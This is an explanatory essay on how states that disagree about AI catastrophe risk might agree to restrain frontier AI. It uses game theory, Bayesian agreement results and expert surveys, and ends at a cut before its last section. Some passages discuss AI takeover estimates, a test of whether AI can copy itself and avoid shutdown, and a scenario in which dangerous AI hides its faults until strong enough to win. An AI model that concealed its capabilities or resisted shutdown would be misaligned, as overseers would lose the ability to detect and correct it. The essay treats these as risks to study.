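# Reaching agreement on AI restraint when parties disagree about catastrophe risk

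## What the parties disagree about, and the concepts needed

AI restraint means slowing, capping or halting the development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. Supporters fear that these systems could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Opponents mostly reply that this is unlikely, or that a rival country would continue anyway. A halt in one country achieves little if another continues, so most proposals depend on an agreement between states, above all the United States and China.

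Such proposals now have substantial backing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. In July 2026 a group of 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the frontier*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites this statement among several recent texts on the question.

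Suppose two states are considering a halt. One thinks unrestrained development has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent loss of control, and the other puts the chance at 1%. These numbers are their catastrophe estimates, so the first is the high-estimate state and the second is the low-estimate state. The figures are illustrative, but AI researchers are also divided, with roughly half putting the chance of something this bad at 10% or more. The high-estimate state sees a halt as an obvious precaution, while the low-estimate state thinks it would mean giving up a great deal to guard against something unlikely.

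### Four disagreements

These states may disagree about how likely catastrophe is, how bad it would be, what winning the race is worth, and whether a rival would comply. Any of these disagreements can lead a government to refuse to sign, and each calls for a different remedy. Inspectors can reassure a government that fears cheating, but not one that refuses because it thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1%.

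Likelihood and severity are the easiest to confuse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a model where two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Severity is a separate number, C, on a scale where winning the race safely is worth 1, and C can be larger than 1. A rational state's choice depends roughly on the product of likelihood and severity. With invented numbers, a state that puts the risk at 20% and C at 2 expects to lose 0.4, and so does a state that puts the risk at 1% and C at 40. Those two states could agree on policy even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

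Parties can disagree about severity even when the catastrophe would kill everyone, because C is a comparison with other outcomes. A government that regards life under a rival's domination as nearly as bad as extinction will accept a good deal of extinction risk to avoid domination. Governments may also differ on how much weight to give people not yet born.

The parties also disagree about how much the winner would gain. Roussel and colleagues represent this by a winner's advantage that runs from 0, where coming first brings no edge, to 1, where the winner takes everything. People who argue for racing usually assume a value near 1. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe this as assuming a decisive military advantage, meaning that the first state to build superintelligence could defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If AI instead spreads gradually through economies,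 as earlier industrial technologies did, the leader may gain much less.

But views about the prize are connected to views about the likelihood of catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grow extremely fast, and that theory also puts the risk of losing control highest in that case. So a government that expects total victory from AI and negligible danger from it holds two beliefs that are hard to reconcile.

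Disagreements about compliance concern the rival's behavior, not AI. Two governments could both put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and still race because each expects the other to cheat. Roussel and colleagues call this situation the world of Trust, in which both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone.

### Priors and private information

A prior is the probability that a party assigns to a hypothesis before seeing a given piece of evidence. Updating is changing that probability in response to the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds should equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false.

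Suppose both states agree that a worrying laboratory incident is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. After such an incident, the high-estimate state moves from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 43% (3 to 4), and the low-estimate state moves from 1% (1 to 99) to about 3% (3 to 99). Both have responded correctly to the same event, and the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to about 40. Three independent incidents of this strength, including the first, would bring the low-estimate state to about 21%, roughly where the other began, and the high-estimate state to about 87%.

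One possible source of the original gap is private information, meaning facts that one party has and another lacks, such as the results of secret safety tests. Disclosure can help in that case. The standard way to make this precise is the common prior assumption, under which parties would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. *The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay, 2005) describes this as the assumption that the players' beliefs all come from updating "a single prior over a commonly known set of states", where a state is a possible way the world could be.

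The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the best-known result about common priors in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows this, and so on without end.

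In his example, two people begin by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who saw heads now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the one who saw tails gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has made a number of tosses unknown to the other, one exchange may not be enough, but further exchanges will bring them to the same estimate.

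Governments fall short of this. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof, including that it is common knowledge which prior the parties share and that each updates on it correctly. The parties also have to believe each other. The political scientist James Fearon made this central to his account of why wars happen, observing in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states can get a better deal by misrepresenting what they know. The same incentive exists in talks about AI, where a state that hopes to be paid for halting has reason to hide its own alarming test results, and a state that wants its rival to halt has reason to exaggerate them. Disclosure therefore resolves a difference in private information only when the other side can check what is disclosed.

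The other possibility is that the states have different priors. Aumann noted that reconciling estimates makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not where the differences in priors are "innate". Scholars have long disputed whether rational parties can differ in this way. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that truly rational agents with identical information reach identical probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. Fey and Ramsay, by contrast, ask what different priors are if they don't come from education, culture or experience, all of which count as information.

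Whether people with the same facts can disagree and still be fully rational matters less to a negotiator than it seems, because sharing documents does not close the gap either way. Fearon does not call such disagreement fully rational, but he finds it entirely plausible that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions because the world is complicated.

More evidence may not settle the disagreement either. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) studied two people with different priors who see the same endless stream of evidence but are slightly unsure how to interpret it. They proved that even a vanishingly small doubt of this kind, if it takes the right form, can leave both people nearly certain that they will never agree. In one of their examples, traces of nuclear residue at three sites suggest a secret weapons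 programme, but traces everywhere in the country suggest a faulty detector. Similarly, a very long run of clean safety tests could reassure one government and make another suspect the tests.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether two parties differ in their priors or in their private information. Fey and Ramsay construct a case in which two countries share a prior and both put one country's chance of winning a war at 1/3. After both learn the same fact, one stays at 1/3 and the other moves to 1/2, because each combines the fact with different private information. So two governments' different reactions to the same report don't by themselves show that their priors differ. It seems sensible to try checkable disclosure first and to infer different priors only from the disagreement that remains.

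Much of the formal work on AI races sets both problems aside. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that both countries have the same information and perceive the risks the same way. It lists incomplete information and differing perceptions as separate extensions for future work.

### What each side gets if talks fail

A party's no-agreement outcome is what it expects to get without a deal. It sets the worst terms the party will accept, and the two parties' minimums together determine the range of possible agreements.

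In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20), and both prefer any split that gives each side more than that. If each is instead certain of winning, each values the fight at $80. The least they will accept then adds up to $160, so no division of $100 will satisfy both.

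Without an agreement on AI restraint, the states race, and all four disagreements affect what a state thinks the race is worth. Fearon's numbers extend to this case if catastrophe wipes out the winnings. The high-estimate state then values the race at 80% of $50, minus $20, which is $20. The low-estimate state values it at 99% of $50, minus $20, which is $29.50. Both would accept any deal that gives the high-estimate state between $20 and $70.50. If the high-estimate state had also put catastrophe at 1%, its minimum would have been $29.50. Its greater worry about catastrophe therefore weakens its bargaining position, because the only deals this adds to the range are ones that give it less than $29.50.

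This example assumes that an agreement preserves the full $100. Fearon can show that a deal always exists, if the stakes are divisible and neither side likes to gamble, because both sides know that fighting wastes something. A state with a low estimate of catastrophe risk may instead think that the halt wastes years of medical, economic and military benefits from AI. In that case, there may be no deal that both sides would accept.

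### Dominant strategies, prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

The tables that follow show how a state ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), but not how much better one outcome is than another.

A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player better than the alternative whatever the other player does. Here is one state's ranking in which racing is dominant:

| This state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
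|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 2 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 3 |

This state gets 4 from racing and 2 from restraint if the rival restrains, and 3 from racing and 1 from restraint if the rival races. It also prefers a race by both to a halt by both, so even with perfect inspection it would not sign an agreement to halt unless it got something in return. A government that puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and expects a large prize could easily have this ranking.

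In a prisoner's dilemma racing is still dominant for each state, but both would rather have mutual restraint than a mutual race. The first number in each cell is State A's ranking and the second is State B's:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state does better by racing, so both race and end up with a payoff of 2 each when they could have had 3. An enforceable treaty would help both, but each would have a reason to break a treaty that couldn't be enforced.

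A stag hunt differs only in that each party's best outcome is mutual restraint, rather than racing ahead while the other holds back.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither state has a dominant strategy here, because each should restrain if it expects the other to restrain and race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone, so mutual restraint is not certain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a numerical version has two hunters who get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who settles for a hare always gets 3. If the partner is equally likely to choose either, hunting the stag is worth 2 on average and hunting the hare is worth 3.

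Writers on AI disagree about which game best describes the AI race between states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is very hard when no third party can enforce it. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches the same conclusion after taking into account the benefits of cooperation and deterrence.

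Abraham and colleagues show that the answer depends on the payoffs. In their model, the country that builds artificial general intelligence first gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either cuts corners to go faster. Evenly matched countries each have a 0.5 chance of coming first. A cautious country facing a hasty one has a smaller chance, x, so cutting corners against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If it is worth more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game has the structure of a stag hunt.

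In that model, both countries share one value of c, which combines likelihood with severity. If we extend the model by giving each state its own c, the high-estimate state may have stag-hunt rankings while the low-estimate state has prisoner's dilemma rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes a mixed game like this. The player with the dominant strategy defects, the other foresees this and defects too, and both would have preferred cooperation. So the debate over which game describes AI may have no single answer, and one state's low estimate can be enough to start a race.

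### Why extinction is an unusual thing to disagree about

Two insurers who disagree about the chance of a flood can look up how often the river has flooded. No such record exists for extinction through AI, because it has never happened and there are no earlier superintelligences whose failures could be counted. Estimates have to rest on theory, analogy and the behaviour of weaker systems, and people can reasonably weigh these differently. The parties can't learn from repetition either. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence as a one-time event that ends the game, so a state has no later round in which to apply what it learned.

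The parties also can't settle their disagreement by waiting to see who was right. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late. If the catastrophe is human extinction, no one will be left to settle the argument. Some people might survive a permanent loss of control, but they would be unable to enforce an agreement.

Survival would also be weak evidence about which estimate was right. Suppose an observer thinks the 20% and 1% estimates are equally likely to be correct, and no catastrophe occurs. The first estimate gave that outcome an 80% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the observer should now favour the low estimate by about 55 to 45.

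## How far apart the estimates are and why evidence has not closed the gap

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from below 1% to above 99%. The largest collection comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

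Small changes in wording moved the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI, the median doubled to 10%. Every catastrophe of that kind also counts under the broader question, so the answer to the narrower question should have been lower. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to picture. Across the survey's different questions, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The common claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk therefore relies on the top of that range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the bottom, 37.8%, which comes from a question premised on AI eventually outperforming humans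 at all tasks.

### Newer estimates, and what they measure

Those answers are now three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute collects newer ones through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 AI experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. So some of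 the disagreement about catastrophe is about how fast AI will progress. Two experts who agree on how dangerous each scenario is could still report very different overall probabilities if they expect different progress by 2030.

Experts and superforecasters were closer on smaller disasters. Experts put the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Panelists disagreed more about whether a disaster could grow to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before one that large could happen.

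Some surveys that report high numbers ask about something much milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But the study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

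The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a far higher figure in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* considers a case in which AI progress at full speed takes 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive work. In that case, risk assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75%, or around 40% if a regulator caps the risk each company may create. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how hard AI is to control. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the 75% figure in an economic model of competing AI companies, as the top of a range from 25% to 75%.

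Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke of a high risk of AI takeover within three years in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto. Wells (2026) quotes his definition of takeover in *Driverless*: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

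Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This estimate is easy to confuse with the other two, but it is about what AI could do, and a takeover also requires the AI to try.

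| Who and when | What they estimated | Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | AI experts on its panel | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
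| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Irreversible takeover during full-speed development | The group's worked example | 75% |
| Christiano, November 2026, from EconoTimes | Takeover within three years if companies take no proactive steps | One person | Near 50% |

Lists of individual estimates mix different definitions of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, with a warning that their timeframes and definitions differ. It also lists Paul Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for AI takeover at the time was 22%.

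Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support any of these probabilities and that a percentage makes a guess look scientific. Her example is the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". She is right that these estimates don't come from counting past cases, but a government deciding whether to restrain AI acts on some view of the risk even if it never writes down a number. Her essay also shows how estimates can change when they are repeated. Shortly after quoting the statement, she restates its deadline as 2030.

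Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from Grace's, three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives several likely reasons, the first being that the audience chose to attend.

Better surveys would remove some of this spread, but much would remain. Even among researchers who answered the same question, many gave very low estimates and others gave very high ones.

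### The beliefs behind the estimates

One explanation is that sceptics haven't read the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people in AI, most of whom had written conference papers, and got 111 responses. He asked how familiar they were with technical ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

The answers fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also want artificial general intelligence sooner than people in the other cluster do, who see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

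The tool group also knew less about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

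Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Many of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

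He also tested whether reading changes people's views by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. None produced a statistically significant change in views. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a good briefing paper would settle the disagreement.

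Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points on which experts disagree. They took what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026 and used language models to break it down into conclusions and supporting premises. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found 7,526 pairs with incompatible conclusions. In each of these pairs, they looked for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement in the pair.

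| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests disagreed much less about present facts than one would expect from how much they discussed them. They disagreed mainly about how AI causes its effects and what will happen next. For example, Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that past countermeasures are no guide, because an existential failure allows no second chance.

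The study covers podcast guests, not diplomats, and the reasons people give on a podcast may not be why they hold their views. Governments also disagree about the value of winning and whether a rival would cheat, which these arguments hardly cover. Within these limits, the study suggests that experts disagree much more about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad it would be. Koçak and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle causal claims and forecasts, but not values. This is difficult for AI because the decisive forecasts concern systems that nobody has built.

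### Two attempts to make experts persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether long, well-paid argument can narrow the gap between estimates, which short readings had not done. Its first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament as a meeting of two groups with different claims to know the future. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's written arguments.

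The organisers paid for accuracy on questions with early answers and for explanations that persuaded other people. They couldn't score forecasts about 2100 for accuracy, so they rewarded participants for correctly anticipating other forecasters' predictions. This gives participants a reason to understand the other side, but it is a weaker incentive than being paid for accuracy.

After months of debate, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The organisers reported that the estimates had converged very little, and the gap was wider on AI than on any other danger.

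On 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The experts were less wrong on that question, but this does not show that they are right about extinction, because a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will lose control of it. The overall tie gives an outsider little reason to prefer either group.

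The second attempt was smaller and more intensive. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent about two months reading, discussing and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

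The concerned group's estimates moved a little, and the sceptics' hardly at all. The researchers doubted that misunderstanding explained much of this, since participants could describe the other side's arguments well. They gave more weight to differences in long-run expectations and in general outlook, such as how much proof an unprecedented claim needs. Koçak and colleagues cite this project as support for their finding that values are not the main problem.

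The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Many sceptics evidently take the danger seriously but expect it to arrive later or in a less final form. But a difference over timing matters as much as any other for an agreement that must bind governments this decade.

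Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

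Simple probability explains why even a good crux does so little. Call the catastrophe C and the alarming test result E. For a person whose probabilities are consistent, C and E together can't be more likely than C alone, which gives:

P(C given E) ≤ P(C) / P(E)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and thinks an alarming result has a 5% chance of appearing. If it appears, it can raise the sceptic's estimate to at most 2.4%. For a result to raise the estimate to 20%, the sceptic must have given that result no more than a 0.6% chance beforehand. So only a result that the sceptic considers almost impossible could bring the two sides into agreement. Such results do happen, and forecasters who gave the mathematics gold medal a 2.3% chance have seen one that was nearly as surprising, but a negotiator can't plan on it.

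People can usually name evidence that would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew out 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views of AI risk. This shows that they are open to evidence, but evidence that changes each person's view won't necessarily bring two people's views closer together.

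Both tests took place before most of the recent progress in AI, and the second deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so repeating them now might give different results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Because they moved in the same direction, the gap between them may not have narrowed.

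### Why theory predicts that they should agree

These failures are puzzling given Aumann's theorem that people with a common prior can't have different estimates that are common knowledge. The theorem doesn't describe how people reach agreement, but *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) does. It proves that if two such people take turns announcing their probabilities and update on each announcement, they will reach the same number after finitely many turns, even if they never reveal their evidence.

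An example shows how numbers alone can do this. Suppose there are nine equally likely scenarios, numbered 1 to 9, and only scenarios 3 and 4 end in catastrophe. State A can tell whether the true scenario is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. State B can tell whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each state knows which groups the other can tell apart. The true scenario is 1.

1. A knows that the answer is 1, 2 or 3, one of which is catastrophic, so A announces 1/3.
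2. B knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, two of which are catastrophic. A's announcement rules out only 7, 8 and 9, so B announces 1/2.
3. A now learns that the answer is between 1 and 4, but already knew this, so A repeats 1/3.
4. The repetition is news to B. If the answer had been 4, A would have started with the group 4–6, used B's announcement to rule out 5 and 6, and announced certain catastrophe. B therefore rules out 4, and drops to 1/3.

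B changed its estimate because A kept the same one. In principle, then, if a superforecaster and an expert argue for months and neither changes their estimate, each should treat the other's unchanged estimate as evidence.

The result requires a common prior, faultless updating and honest reports. It also requires that each party know which scenarios the other could tell apart, though not what the other saw, and that the number of different things each could have learned be finite.

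The tournament forecasters were not bargaining, so they had less reason to lie than governments do. Different priors are the obvious explanation for their disagreement, but distrust of each other's judgment could also explain it. An expert may think that superforecasters don't understand the technology, and a superforecaster may think that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety experts. Each then has a reason to give the other's estimate less weight, so their estimates can remain different even if their priors were identical. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The practical result for a government is much the same either way, except that distrust of the other side's judgment may ease as the two sides work together.

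Economists have been reluctant to give up the common prior. Their main reasons are that rationality requires it, that experience teaches everyone the same probabilities, and that without it a model could explain anything. Morris examined these reasons and found none convincing. The argument from experience looks especially weak for AI catastrophe, since nobody has experienced one. The third concern is more serious, because a theorist can always attribute a failed negotiation to different priors after the fact. One safeguard is to fix both priors at the start and accept whatever result follows.

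If one state's prior probability of catastrophe is 20% and the other's is 1%, the first state's odds are about 25 times the second's. When the two states share all their information and agree about what it means, Bayes' rule multiplies both states' odds by the same number. The ratio therefore stays at about 25, however much evidence they share.

The ratio between the two states' odds stays fixed, but it matters less as evidence accumulates. If one state's odds are a million to one and the other's are 25 million to one, both are practically certain. With enough evidence whose meaning both accept, the two states will end up agreeing whatever priors they started with. This argument doesn't cover cases where they interpret the evidence differently.

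### What a year without an AI disaster shows

A year without a serious AI disaster is a signal that both states can observe clearly. The numbers in this example are invented, and "dangerous" describes a world where unrestrained development ends in catastrophe.

Suppose first that both states read the signal the same way, expecting visible disasters in 10% of years if the world is dangerous and in 2% if it is safe. A quiet year then has a 90% chance in the dangerous world and a 98% chance in the safe one, so each quiet year multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The two states' estimates slowly converge. After ten quiet years, the high-estimate state's falls from 20% to about 10%, and the low-estimate state's from 1% to 0.4%. After thirty, they are at about 2% and 0.1%.

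Suppose the high-estimate state has a different theory. It thinks dangerous AI systems would hide their faults until they were strong enough to win, while harmless systems would fail clumsily and in public. It therefore expects disasters in 1% of years in the dangerous world and 5% in the safe one. Each quiet year now multiplies its odds of danger by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so its estimate rises to 27% after ten quiet years. After thirty, although both states have seen the same evidence and followed Bayes' rule, the high estimate has risen to 46% and the low one has fallen to 0.1%.

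Real experts hold milder versions of these theories. LeCun thinks countermeasures keep up with new technology, and on that view a year without disaster is further evidence that they do. On Yampolskiy's view, a year without disaster from weaker systems is very little evidence about the one failure that matters.

One might hope that each state would eventually notice that its theory was wrong. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each party is unsure how often a signal would appear in each world, but eventually learns exactly how often it really appears. In the AI example, both states would learn the true long-run share of quiet years. Call it *q*. Each state's final odds are then:

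final odds of danger = prior odds × (how strongly it expected *q* in a dangerous world) / (how strongly it expected *q* in a safe world)

The ratio on the right is normally a finite number, such as 3 or 1/3. The states learn only the value of *q* from endless data, so all that data counts as only a single observation, and further years add nothing once they know *q*. If a state considers *q* equally likely in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and its estimate does not change.

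This still matters when both parties are almost sure how to read the signal, though the reason is less obvious. In the first case, both states expect 90% of years to be quiet in a dangerous world and 98% in a safe one. If the true share turns out to be 95%, neither prediction was right, and each state has to judge which error is more plausible. Its judgment depends on how it spreads its small remaining doubt across other possible shares.

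- If large errors are only somewhat less believable than small ones, the question stays open. Suppose that the plausibility of an error falls with the square of its size. The dangerous-world prediction missed by five points and the safe-world prediction by three, so the ratio is 9/25. The states end at about 8% and 0.4%, and they stay there forever. Making the initial doubt smaller doesn't help, because it makes both errors less believable in the same proportion.
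- If the plausibility of an error falls very steeply, as in a bell curve, the nearer prediction wins overwhelmingly as the initial doubt shrinks. Both states then end up almost certain that the world is safe.

Permanent disagreement is therefore possible but not inevitable. It depends on whether the parties seriously allow for being badly wrong about the signal, as they probably should with a technology this new.

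The real situation is harder than the model in two ways. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the signals all come from the same process, but AI systems become more capable each year, so a 2025 without serious incidents is weak evidence about the systems of 2030. The states will also have only a few years of data, which is too little for their estimates to converge even if they agree on what a year without serious incidents means.

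More years without a catastrophe therefore can't do much to narrow the gap between two governments that disagree in this way, but evidence about the disputed theory could do more. If the high-estimate state believes that dangerous systems would hide their faults, experiments on whether AI systems conceal what they can do would test that belief directly. A state that expects concealment may also expect a good deceiver to pass the experiment, so a reassuring result might not persuade it. But both governments can at least be asked in advance which results would count against their views. If one can't name any, the other learns that more testing won't change that government's position.

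## When a difference in estimates prevents restraint

Two governments can disagree about the risk of catastrophe and still make the same choice. Their disagreement changes the outcome only when one estimate is high enough to make restraint worthwhile and the other is not. The threshold estimate is the level above which a state prefers restraint, provided its rival also restrains itself.

### The threshold estimate

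In the simplest model, both states have halted, and each counts that situation as zero. If one of them resumes alone, it is sure to build superintelligence first. It then either wins safely and gains G, or causes a catastrophe and loses L, along with everyone else. A state that puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects racing to bring (1 − p)G − pL. It does better to stay halted if pL is larger than (1 − p)G, which is the same as:

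p > 1 / (1 + L/G)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It is 50% if the two are equally large, and 1% if the catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

A state with a 20% estimate therefore prefers to halt whenever L is more than four times G, while a state with a 1% estimate needs L to be more than 99 times G. If the ratio is between 4 and 99, they choose differently even if they agree on it. Someone who thinks that a 1% chance of extinction is already intolerable is assuming a ratio above 99, and persuading a low-estimate government of that ratio would work as well as changing its estimate. This may be hard, because a leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing could put a very high value on winning.

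The formula applies when the rival has halted, so it leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race. In this model, fear of losing can explain why a state races when it expects its rival to race, but not why it would break a halt that its rival is keeping.

### What the published models add

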